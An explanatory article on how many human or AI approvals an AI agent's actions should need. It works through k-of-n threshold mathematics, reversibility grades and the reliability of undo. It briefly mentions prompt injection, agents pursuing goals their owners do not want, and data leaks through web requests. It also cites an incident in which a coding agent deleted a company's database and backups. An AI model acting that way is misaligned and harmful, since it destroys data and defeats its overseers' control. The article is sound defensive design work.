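# How many approvals an AI agent's action should need: k-of-n thresholds by reversibility and stakes

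## What does it mean to require k of n approvals?

A k-of-n approval rule lets an action go ahead only once at least k of n approvers, all named in advance, have agreed to it. Armed forces and banks have long used such rules, and cloud-computing companies now sell them as software. An AI agent is an AI model that can use software tools to run commands, change files or send payments by itself. Any organisation that runs AI agents has to decide which of these actions should wait for approval, and how many approvals each should need.

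Suppose a company has an agent that manages its data storage. The agent finds a set of four-year-old backups that cost money every month, and asks to delete them. The company has named three approvers for such requests (a database engineer, the head of infrastructure and a lawyer), and the agent needs approval from any two of them. This is a 2-of-3 rule, where k is 2 and n is 3. The two approvals that satisfy the rule are the deletion's quorum.

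*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, already covers almost exactly this case. It includes a control called dual authorization for the deletion or destruction of backups. The control's text, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, calls for two people qualified to judge whether the deletion fits the organisation's policies.

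An approval gate is software that makes the agent wait between requesting an action and executing it. *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes the gate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs. When a requester, which can be an "individual or entity", attempts a protected operation, the gate holds it as pending and emails the approvers, who review the details and respond. If enough of them approve within 24 hours, the operation runs automatically with the requester's permissions; otherwise it lapses.

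In the data company Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, by contrast, the requester still has to run the command after it is approved. They have three days to resubmit the original command word for word, and the system checks it against the approved one. This seems safer for an agent in at least one respect. If two people agreed to delete those particular backups, a command that also deleted last month's would not match.

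### From any one approver to all of them

The gate can fail in two ways. A false approval lets a harmful action through, such as deleting the old backups when they hold the only copy of records that a court has ordered the company to keep. A false refusal blocks a harmless action. If the backups are worthless duplicates and the approvers block the deletion, the company keeps paying for storage it does not need.

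If k is 1, any one approver can let the action through. The action goes ahead if the head of infrastructure clicks "approve" without reading, even if the lawyer and the engineer have both spotted the court order. If k is 3, all three must approve, so each has a veto and can block the action by refusing or by not answering. An approver who is on holiday can therefore block it without knowing.

Each extreme therefore creates single points of failure, meaning one approver or component whose error, compromise or absence defeats the whole arrangement. Under a 1-of-3 rule, one bad approval can cause harm, and under a 3-of-3 rule, one absent approver can stop useful work. A 2-of-3 rule tolerates one bad approval or one absence, though the gate itself can still fail or someone can bypass it.

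An action goes ahead once k of the n approvers approve it, even if the action is bad. A good action is blocked once n − k + 1 approvers withhold approval, because only k − 1 are then left to approve it.

| Rule | Approvals that let a bad action through | Refusals or silences that block a good action |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |

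The two numbers in each row always add up to n + 1. With a fixed group of approvers, raising one number by one therefore lowers the other by one, and only a larger group can raise both. The numbers count failures but don't reflect how likely those failures are. Going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 leaves the first number at 2 but raises the number of pairs who could wrongly approve from three to ten. Finding the best k requires a formula that includes how often approvers err and how bad each kind of error is.

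The letters k and n come from cryptography. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir showed how to split a secret, such as an encryption key, into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. In one of his examples, a company signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive the whole signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise requires three signatures, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir also noted that some people can hold more pieces than others. If the president has three pieces and each vice-president has two, the president can sign alone, while a vice-president needs one other executive.

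For protecting keys, Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, of which 2-of-3 is the smallest useful case. The owner can lose one piece and still recover the key, and a thief who steals one piece learns nothing about the key. This carries over only partly to approvals, because a piece of a key can be lost or stolen, but an approver can also misread a request. The gate receives the same approval whether an honest approver misunderstood the request or a thief used that approver's password.

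Commercial products build some of this reasoning into their settings. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and two approvals, so the smallest possible rule is 2-of-3 and a single approval is never enough. It also advises customers to keep the threshold below the total number of approvers, which avoids requiring unanimity. Snowflake allows 1 to 20 required approvals, defaults to 2, and recommends at least 2 for every rule.

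Two systems with the same k and n can still treat an objection differently. On Snowflake's system, one "reject" vote ends the request immediately, so under a 2-of-5 rule any of the five approvers can veto a request by objecting, though not by staying silent. AWS counts silence as rejection, but a request passes if approvals reach the threshold, so under the same rule a lone objector can't block a request that two others approve.

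### Where approval rules come from, and what they guard against

Institutions adopted these rules against different threats, and the threat explains a good deal about the form each rule took.

The best-known example is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), its purpose is to ensure that a lone individual cannot perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, which covers both honest mistakes and disloyal insiders. At least two authorised people must be present during any task in a "no-lone zone". Leaving one person alone with a weapon is a reportable violation even if that person touches nothing, because it creates an opportunity to tamper.

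Each member of the two-person team must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry to the zone may not pair up with someone inside it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) also requires both people to be able to spot incorrect procedures, and describes the rule as one of the layers of protection meant to reduce single points of failure.

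At the Minuteman missile launch centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, two officers had to turn their keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. This is a 2-of-2 rule, in which each officer has a veto. A launch also needed a "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post, so the two officers in one bunker could not launch on their own.

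Banks use a similar arrangement called maker-checker, in which a maker creates a payment and a second person, the checker, approves it. According to Citi's *Why Dual Approval Matters*, the checker should have the same level of authentication as the maker, and large or sensitive transactions can have up to nine levels of approval. Kayhan (2024), also writing for Citi, argues for the control on the grounds that even clever, well-trained people make mistakes. Regulators have also been concerned about dishonest staff. In 2015 Nigeria's central bank ordered deposit-taking banks to adopt maker-checker controls and two-factor authentication, and regalert.today's *Circular on Implementation of two Factor Authentication for Internal Banking Processes* (2015) gives insider abuse as the particular concern.

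Maker-checker involves two people but only one approval, since the maker is the requester, so k is 1. In the backup case, the agent is the maker, and a 2-of-3 rule requires approval from two checkers. By default, however, Snowflake counts a requester's own approval towards the total if the requester is also an approver, so a threshold of 2 then requires only one other person.

Maker-checker is one application of a broader principle, separation of duties. An organisation divides a process so that no one person controls all of it, rather than counting votes on a single decision. For example, the employee who authorises a payment does not also hold the money, keep the ledger and reconcile the accounts. This mainly guards against fraud by an insider, who could otherwise both commit and hide it, but it also catches errors. Under internal control principles published by the Reserve Bank of India,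 banks should segregate duties and avoid giving staff conflicting responsibilities, and their controls should include approvals and authorisations. An approval rule is weak without this separation. If the head of infrastructure chooses the approvers, sets the threshold and sits on the panel, a 2-of-3 rule may not provide two independent approvals.

Multi-party approval in cloud services (also known as multi-party authorization) is the most recent of these institutions, and protection against stolen accounts is a bigger part of its design. When AWS (2025) introduced it for isolated backup vaults, it said the feature was meant to prevent any one person from making changes alone. Snowflake's version became generally available on 4 August 2026 (Kawabata, 2026). Its documentation describes a ransomware attack in which someone who has taken over one administrator's account could switch off multi-factor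 authentication or deactivate the customer's encryption keys, locking the company out of its own data. If a second approval is required, the attacker needs another account. Snowflake also mentions the older threats of insiders and misconfiguration.

### What changes when the requester is an AI agent

An agent's bad request can come from any of these sources. The agent may have misjudged which backups are old, which is ordinary error. It may be pursuing something its owner does not want, like a disloyal insider. Or an attacker may have planted instructions in a document the agent read (prompt injection), which has an effect like that of a stolen account. In all of these cases, the approvers see the same request, often with a justification the agent wrote.

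The bigger change from earlier uses is probably the number of requests. The products above suit occasional events. AWS gives approvers 24 hours, and Snowflake's default is three days. If an agent makes 200 requests in a working day, and each needs two approvals that take five minutes of careful reading, the reading adds up to more than 33 hours a day, or about 11 hours for each of three approvers. These figures are illustrative, but under any plausible figures people could not comfortably check everything a busy agent does. Agents can also produce commands, and explanations of them, faster than anyone can read them. This makes it hard to meet the Air Force's condition that each person be able to detect a wrong step promptly, however many approvers there are.

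One response is to require approval for fewer actions. Another is to let AI models act as approvers, since they can read at the agent's pace. Not all existing products allow this; Snowflake, for example, bars service users (software accounts) from approving. The older rules could also mostly assume that the second approver was a different mind from the first. That assumption is less safe with AI approvers, because three copies of one model, given the same request, may be closer to one approver than to three.

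How many approvals an action should need, if any, depends largely on its reversibility and its stakes. An action is reversible to the degree that someone can undo its effects in time, with little effort and expense compared with the harm. Its stakes are the size of the loss if the action is wrong and nobody undoes it. The agent's deletion could have almost any degree of reversibility and almost any stakes. The storage system might keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days or erase them at once, and the files might be one of five copies or the only record of what customers are owed.

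Whether a command is reversible can depend on settings that other commands change. Snowflake requires approval for changes to the setting that controls how long old data stays retrievable, as well as for more obviously dangerous operations. If an agent could shorten that period without approval and then delete some files, each request would look minor, but together they would make the files impossible to restore.

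## How many approvals are best when approvers err independently?

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many members of a committee should have to agree before a company funds a project. They assumed n equally able members who each examine the project and vote on it under a k-of-n rule. The same model fits a panel of approvers deciding whether an agent may delete backups.

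Every action in the model is either good or bad, and nobody knows which when the request arrives. An approver approves a good action with probability p_G and a bad one with probability p_B. If p_G is 0.95 and p_B is 0.2, the approver blocks one good action in 20 and lets through one bad action in five. An approver is informative only if p_G is higher than p_B. The model also assumes approvers err independently, so if one misses a problem, the others are no more likely to miss it. This assumption is too favorable to real panels, whose members often miss the same things.

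### Putting a price on the two mistakes

How strict the panel should be depends on how common bad requests are and what each kind of mistake costs. The cost ratio, κ (kappa), combines these:

κ = (chance the action is bad × cost of a false approval) / (chance it is good × cost of a false refusal)

Suppose the agent makes one bad deletion request for every hundred good ones, and refusing a good one wastes $1,000 on storage. If a wrong deletion would also cost $1,000, κ is 0.01. If it would cost $100,000, κ is 1, and approving everything would cost the same as refusing everything. At $10 million, κ is 100. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) suggests estimating the odds from past cases in which the right answer later became clear, and putting both costs in the same unit.

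The panel's expected loss is then:

loss = (1 − chance of accepting a good action) + κ × (chance of accepting a bad action)

A panel that refuses everything has a loss of 1, and one that approves everything has a loss of κ. The two chances come from the binomial formula. If each approver approves with probability p, the chance that at least k of n approve is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

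The last two factors give the chance that j particular approvers approve and the rest refuse. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from n. Setting p to p_G gives the chance of accepting a good action, and setting it to p_B gives the chance of accepting a bad one. For example, under a 4-of-5 rule with p_B at 0.2, the chance of accepting a bad action is 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5, or about 0.7%.

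Here are all five thresholds for a panel of five, with p_G = 0.95 and p_B = 0.2:

| Rule | Good actions blocked | Bad actions approved | Loss at κ = 0.01 | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | under 0.001% | 67.2% | 0.0067 | 0.672 | 67.2 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.003% | 26.3% | 0.0027 | 0.263 | 26.3 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 0.0017 | 0.059 | 5.8 |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.67% | 0.0227 | 0.029 | 0.69 |
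| 5-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 0.2262 | 0.227 | 0.26 |

The best threshold is 3 at κ = 0.01, 4 at κ = 1 and 5 at κ = 100. Requiring five approvals instead of four lets through about a twentieth as many bad actions but blocks ten times as many good ones, so the fifth approval is worth requiring only when a false approval is very harmful.

### The formula for the best threshold

It's possible to find the best k without filling in a table. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the outcome only for requests that get exactly k approvals, which the panel used to accept and now refuses. So what matters is how much more likely exactly k approvals are when the action is good than when it is bad. This is the likelihood ratio:

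(p_G / p_B)^k × ((1 − p_G) / (1 − p_B))^(n − k)

In the example, each approval multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and each refusal divides it by 0.8/0.05, or 16. A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval because these approvers rarely refuse a good action. Three approvals and two refusals give a ratio of 0.42, so that result is more typical of a bad action. Four approvals and one refusal give about 32, and five approvals give about 2,418.

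The panel should accept an action when this ratio is at least κ, because the evidence for the action then makes up for the odds and costs against it. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a sum, in which approvals add and refusals subtract:

k × ln(p_G / p_B) − (n − k) × ln((1 − p_B) / (1 − p_G)) ≥ ln κ

Collecting the terms in k gives the threshold. The best k is the smallest whole number at or above

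[ln κ + n ln((1 − p_B) / (1 − p_G))] / ln[p_G(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_G))]

Sah derived this formula in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (1990). His earlier work with Stiglitz characterised the best k only indirectly and relied partly on approximations. If the expression is a whole number below n, that number and the next do equally well.

For the panel of five, the second term in the numerator is 5 × ln 16, or 13.86, and the denominator is ln 76, or 4.33. At κ = 1, ln κ is zero, so the result is 3.2, which rounds up to a best k of 4. At κ = 0.01 the result is 2.14, which rounds up to 3, and at κ = 100 it is 4.26, which rounds up to 5.

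The factor of 76 is 16 × 4.75, because changing one refusal to an approval removes a division by 16 and adds a multiplication by 4.75. With the panel fixed at five, κ has to rise 76-fold to justify each further approval, so k grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. The company therefore doesn't need precise estimates of its costs. In the backup example, 4-of-5 is the best rule whether a wrong deletion would cost $50,000 or $3 million. Li and Hai recommend taking a plausible range for κ and checking which thresholds are best for at least one value in it.

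When κ exceeds about 2,400, which in this example means a wrong deletion would cost more than about $240 million, the formula gives a threshold of six approvals, but there are only five approvers. Even unanimous approval is then too little evidence, so the company should refuse the action or find more evidence. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some acceptance rule is profitable. That assumption seems reasonable for a firm choosing investments, but less so for an agent that could delete a company's only records.

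The ceiling depends heavily on how well approvers catch bad actions. If they approve half of all bad actions instead of a fifth, each approval multiplies the ratio by only 1.9, and five approvals multiply it by about 25. Thirteen of these weaker approvers would all have to agree to provide as much evidence as five of the better ones, and requiring all 13 approvals would block about half of all good actions.

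A bigger panel needs a higher threshold too. Sah proved that each additional approver raises the unrounded threshold by more than p_B and less than p_G. In the example it rises by 0.64, so at κ = 1 the best rules are 2-of-3, 4-of-5 and 5-of-7. If a company with a 2-of-3 rule adds two approvers but leaves k at 2, its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.26, whereas if it also raises k to 4, its loss falls to 0.03.

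### When a simple majority is best

The best-known result about group decisions dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides a two-way question by majority vote. Each member errs independently and has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, approaching certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three members, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven. If members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

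Condorcet's jury theorem is the first and simplest of many, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that the premises used to conclude that huge groups are infallible are hard to justify, partly because independence and competence are in tension.

Even where the premises hold, the theorem is about what happens to a majority as the group grows. It takes majority rule as given, and doesn't show that a majority is the right threshold for a particular panel. The formula above can answer that. If approvers are equally good at recognising good and bad actions, so that p_G = p and p_B = 1 − p, it simplifies to

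n/2 + ln κ / (2 ln(p / (1 − p)))

At κ = 1 the second term disappears, and the best rule for an odd panel is a simple majority. If the approvers are right 80% of the time, a majority stays best for any κ between 1/4 and 4. But the approvers in the earlier example are better at passing good actions than at stopping bad ones, so a majority is not the best rule for them even at κ = 1, where 3-of-5 has twice the loss of 4-of-5.

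Li and Hai tested how much this matters for AI approvers. In their study, 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, worked maths solutions, short programs and answers to questions that attract misconceptions. They estimated each model's p_G and p_B on half of the items, used those estimates to choose thresholds for panels of three to nine, and measured the losses on the other half. On a scale where refusing everything scores 100, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing thresholds from error rates and the loss assigned to each kind of error, assuming independent errors, reduced the average to 52.50. Accounting for the models' shared mistakes reduced it by a further 1.73.

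The independent model's gain of about 13% is fairly modest, but the test only covered κ from 0.25 to 4. In that range, a majority would already be best for independent approvers who are right 80% of the time in both directions, so the gain presumably came from models that were less accurate or more lopsided. For actions with a κ of 100 or more, I expect majority voting to do much worse.

### Approvers of unequal skill

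So far every approver has been equally good. Suppose instead that κ is 1 and the database engineer judges 95% of deletion requests correctly, the lawyer 80% and the head of infrastructure 70%. A 2-of-3 rule then reaches the right decision 92.1% of the time, which is worse than letting the engineer decide alone.

Nitzan and Paroush solved this problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The best rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and the weight climbs steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. The engineer's weight is 2.94, the lawyer's 1.39 and the head of infrastructure's 0.85. The last two add up to 2.23, so together they can't outvote the engineer.

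Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, extended the result to unequal odds and costs. In the terms used here, the panel should accept an action when the total weight of those who approve exceeds that of those who refuse by more than ln κ. If ln κ exceeds the panel's combined weight, the approvers can't change the decision, so there is no point in asking them. The theorem assumes that each person is equally accurate on good and bad actions. If someone isn't, their approval and refusal need different weights, as with the 4.75 and the 16 above.

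Counting approvals gives the same decisions as weighting them when any k approvals are enough to clear ln κ and no k − 1 approvals are. For an odd panel at κ = 1, this means the weakest majority must outweigh the strongest minority. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions. If the engineer were right 90% of the time instead of 95%, her weight would be 2.20, just under the others' combined 2.23, and a 2-of-3 majority would be best again. It would be right 90.2% of the time, barely more than the engineer alone.

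A company may struggle to tell these two cases apart, since a hundred checked decisions would barely distinguish an approver who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 95% of the time. A plain count is probably sensible when approvers' accuracies are similar or poorly known. If one approver is clearly much better, the company could give that person more votes, as Shamir's scheme gives a president more pieces of a key. The weights should depend on accuracy, though, and not on rank.

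### When each review costs money

If reviews were free, a company could keep adding independent approvers until it almost never made a mistake. Sah and Stiglitz therefore treat the cost of reviews as central. They found that when reviews become more expensive, the best n and the best k both fall, and n falls by more.

Take the case where a wrong deletion costs $100,000 and κ is 1, and suppose that each review costs $20 of someone's time. With the best threshold for each size of panel, the expected costs per request are:

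| Rule | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | $248 | $20 | $268 |
| 2-of-2 | $136 | $40 | $176 |
| 2-of-3 | $110 | $60 | $170 |
| 3-of-4 | $41 | $80 | $121 |
| 4-of-5 | $29 | $100 | $129 |

The best choice is 3-of-4, because a fifth approver costs $20 and prevents only $12 of expected losses. If reviews cost $100 each, the best rule would be 2-of-2, and at $5 it would be 5-of-7.

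Stakes change the best panel size as well as the threshold. If a wrong deletion costs $10 million and each review costs $20, 7-of-9 and 8-of-10 are about equally good, at roughly $219 per request. Few companies could find nine or ten approvers whose mistakes are independent, so these numbers mainly show the direction of the effect.

If a wrong deletion costs only $1,000 and there is one bad request per hundred good ones, the expected harm is about $10 per request. A single review costs twice that, so the agent should go ahead without approval. The 3-of-5 rule that was best at κ = 0.01 is best only if five people will read the request anyway.

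### Asking one approver at a time

A company can save reviews by asking approvers in turn and stopping once the result can't change. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it stops at the fourth approval or the second refusal. The decisions are the same as if all five had voted, but in the running example a good action needs 4.2 reviews on average and a bad one 2.5.

The statistician Abraham Wald made the number of observations depend on the evidence. His sequential probability ratio test, set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), updates the likelihood ratio after each observation. A system using the test for approvals would accept the action if the ratio reached an upper limit, refuse it if the ratio fell to a lower limit, and otherwise ask another approver.

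Suppose the limits are 100 and 1/50. Three approvals in a row bring the ratio to 107, and the action goes ahead. Two refusals among the first three votes bring it below 1/50, and the panel refuses. With one refusal, the action needs five approvals in total. With the same approvers as before, this procedure blocks about 0.8% of good actions and approves about 0.9% of bad ones. At κ = 1 its loss is 0.017, versus 0.029 for 4-of-5. It uses an average of 3.5 reviews for a good action and 2.6 for a bad one.

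Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the action is good or bad, but the proof covers only the two possibilities that the test assumes. For cases in between, the test can need more observations than a fixed panel would (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Sequential probability ratio test*). If approvers pass an ambiguous request about six times in ten, the ratio could stay between the limits for some time.

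A company also has a limited number of approvers. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best procedure for a team of fixed size when each review has a cost. After each review, the team accepts, rejects or asks for another opinion. The range of results that justify another opinion is narrower when fewer reviewers remain or reviews cost more. Once everyone has voted, the team decides by an ordinary threshold. If additional reviews cost nothing, the team might as well ask everyone at once.

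Asking approvers one at a time takes longer, which matters if they need hours to respond. Koh suggests asking the first few at the same time, since any decision requires a minimum number of reviews. With the limits of 100 and 1/50, a single vote can't settle any request, so the company can always ask two approvers at once without wasting a review.

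## How should the number change with irreversibility and stakes?

Stakes and reversibility both enter the threshold formula through the loss a false approval would cause. If staff can restore wrongly deleted files within an hour, the company loses an hour's work, however valuable the files were. The company therefore has to estimate how completely someone could undo an action and how likely they are to do it in time.

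### Grades of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five grades. The first covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The other four run from exact restoration to no recovery at all:

| Grade | Example | What remains after the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent edits a file that has a saved version history | Nothing |
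| Compensable | The agent charges a customer twice and the company refunds one payment | A fee, and a few days without the money |
| Hard to recover | The agent overwrites a database and staff rebuild it from last week's backup | A week of missing records |
| Irreversible | The agent publishes a secret, sends a message or causes an injury | All of the harm, or nearly all |

Exact restoration is hard to achieve. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. For example, if an agent edits an order file and a supplier ships the goods, restoring the file doesn't bring the goods back.

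The boundaries between the grades are also unclear. Leaking a password is less final than leaking a medical record, because the company can change the password.

A plan with several steps is only as reversible as its least reversible step. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call. The gate scores each step from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible) and gives the whole sequence the lowest score. If an agent posts a customer list on a public page, it can take the page down, but readers will already have seen the list.

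Reversibility also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake and whether the means of undoing it survive. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, also deleted the backups stored with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours.

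Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the deleted data but later recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. It also broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. An approver asked about the deletion beforehand could easily have rated it as more or less reversible than it was.

### What a reliable undo is worth

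If r is the chance that someone undoes a wrong action in time, then:

cost of a false approval = (1 − r) × full loss + r × cost of undoing

Suppose that wrongly approving an action costs $1 million if the action can't be undone. If it can be undone for $1,000, and the undo works 99% of the time, the expected cost falls to $10,990. The 1% of cases in which the undo fails account for $10,000 of that, so making the undo more reliable matters much more than making it cheaper.

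Suppose also that 1% of requests are bad and that a false refusal costs $1,000. The same five approvers as before each approve 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. The best rules are then:

| Chance of undoing in time (r) | Expected cost of a false approval | κ | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 10.1 | 4-of-5 |
| 0.9 | $100,900 | 1.02 | 4-of-5 |
| 0.95 | $50,950 | 0.51 | 4-of-5 |
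| 0.99 | $10,990 | 0.11 | 3-of-5 |
| 0.999 | $1,999 | 0.02 | 3-of-5 |

In this example, a reliable undo lowers the threshold by about one approval. It makes the loss from a false approval 91 times smaller, and a 76-fold change in κ is enough to move the threshold by one. Without an undo, a loss ten times larger raises the unrounded threshold by about half an approval.

An undo that works nine times in ten doesn't change the rule, though. The rule switches to 3-of-5 only when the undo is about 96% reliable, which is hard to achieve because several steps must all succeed. Suppose the company notices 95% of wrong deletions before its retention period ends, the saved copy still exists in 98% of those cases, and staff then restore it successfully 97% of the time. Then r is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90, so the company should still require four approvals.

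Counting approvals understates the value of the undo. Under the best rule in each case, mistakes cost about $90 per request without an undo and $7.50 with the 99% undo. A company that can build a reliable undo should probably build it before looking for more approvers.

### How well undo works for AI agents

Researchers have mostly tried two approaches. One saves checkpoints of the agent's state and returns to them after a mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, restores the agent's working context and its environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. The other, used in Chang and Geng's SagaLLM (2025), pairs each step with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, and runs those actions if the plan fails.

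Checkpoints work best on things the system controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always roll back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can restore only partly. Returning to a checkpoint can also do new harm. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a restored agent may repeat external actions, such as payments, unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect.

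Public reports suggest that recovery features rarely restore everything in real use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public reports on 38 agent systems in practical use and found 128 accounts of someone using a recovery feature on real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback recovered everything in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. One user of the coding tool Aider lost their own unsaved changes when they undid a bad edit. None of the 38 systems offered a way to compensate for effects an agent had already had on outside services.

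These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 accounts the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks, not when an undo works. Still, the figures are a reason for a company to doubt an undo it has never tried.

One common problem with undoing a change is that restoring an old state destroys work done since. In controlled tests for *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's setup, made a second, legitimate change, and then tried to reverse only the first. Restoring a full snapshot wiped out the second change in all 300 tests. Restoring only the affected parts preserved the second change in all 300 tests when the two changes touched different parts of the setup, but in only 159 of 300 when they touched the same part.

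Waghmare and Sufi found similar results with text files. Restoring the saved copy always erased a colleague's later edit. A merge kept the edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. Actions therefore tend to become harder to undo over time, as other people build on the result.

A lost confirmation can also lead an agent to repeat an action that has already succeeded. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200 and the payment goes through, but the network drops the reply. The agent tries again and charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,880 pairs of trials, with each pair testing the same task with and without a fault of this kind. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault, but recovered from it in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced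 duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

The main experiment used two small open-weight models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, so stronger agents may do better. But part of the fix depends on the service the agent calls. Agents recovered every time when the service used a request's identifying key to detect repeats, as in the subscription and wire transfer tasks. Several other services in the test didn't check for repeats, so the key didn't help there.

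Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. In *PrecogUI* (2026), agents operating graphical interfaces resumed their tasks successfully after about 70% to 73% of recoveries, in a test that excluded making purchases and sending messages. Resuming a task isn't the same as undoing harm, so these figures don't estimate r, and they give little reason to assume 96%.

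A company therefore has to measure r on its own systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent agents, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and found none that measured how often recovery succeeds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, with stricter controls on whatever it can't reverse. To be 95% confident that a restore works at least 96% of the time, a company would need about 75 successful tests in a row. Those tests wouldn't show how quickly anyone notices a real mistake.

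### Who should assign the grade?

The people who run the storage or payment system are better placed than the agent to judge whether an action is reversible, because they know what the system keeps and for how long. The agent knows what it is about to do, but if it has misunderstood a command, it will probably misjudge the command's reversibility too. An attacker who controls the agent can also have it describe a leak as a routine edit.

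Tool developers already supply some of this information. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though it warns users not to rely on marks from untrusted sources. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own draft grades for 481 tools and found that the two differed for 118. For 20 tools, the marks would have let the agent proceed where the draft grades called for approval, and for 41 the reverse was true.

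Their own grades are not a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by accepting an AI model's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, while 67 went up and six went down. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count what outsiders might see, and over who would carry out the recovery. A company that doesn't settle these questions in writing can expect similar disagreements among its graders.

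Overstating an action's reversibility costs much more than understating it. Suppose a grader records a $1 million action as having a 99% reliable undo when it has none. The company then requires 3-of-5 approvals instead of 4-of-5, and the expected cost of mistakes rises from about $90 to $580 per request. If the grader instead records no undo when a 99% reliable one exists, the expected cost rises from $7.50 to $23. The first error adds about 30 times as much, so the grader should treat an action as irreversible unless they are about 97% sure that the undo exists.

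Waghmare and Sufi's classifier follows this principle. It gives any unrecognised action the worst grade and lowers a grade only for a narrowly defined form of the action. For example, a database command doesn't get a lower grade just because it begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data, since the command may call a function that writes. If a lower grade depends on a saved copy, the system must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs.

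Grading each action separately can also miss a dangerous sequence. For example, an agent that has just read private data can leak it through an apparently harmless web request by including the data in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi added a guard that raises the grade of outgoing requests once an agent has read data, and replayed recorded runs through it. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a rule requiring approval for every write would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard required 1,904 approvals and the simpler rule required 1,895. All of the improvement came from treating web requests as possible leaks.

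### Setting reversibility against impact

Reversibility alone is a poor basis for deciding which actions to block. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that refused any call scoring below 0.80 for reversibility, using six models on simulated customer service tasks. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the retail tasks, perhaps because the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. The airline gains may not have come from judging reversibility, since a version of the gate that refused almost every change improved one model's results by about as much.

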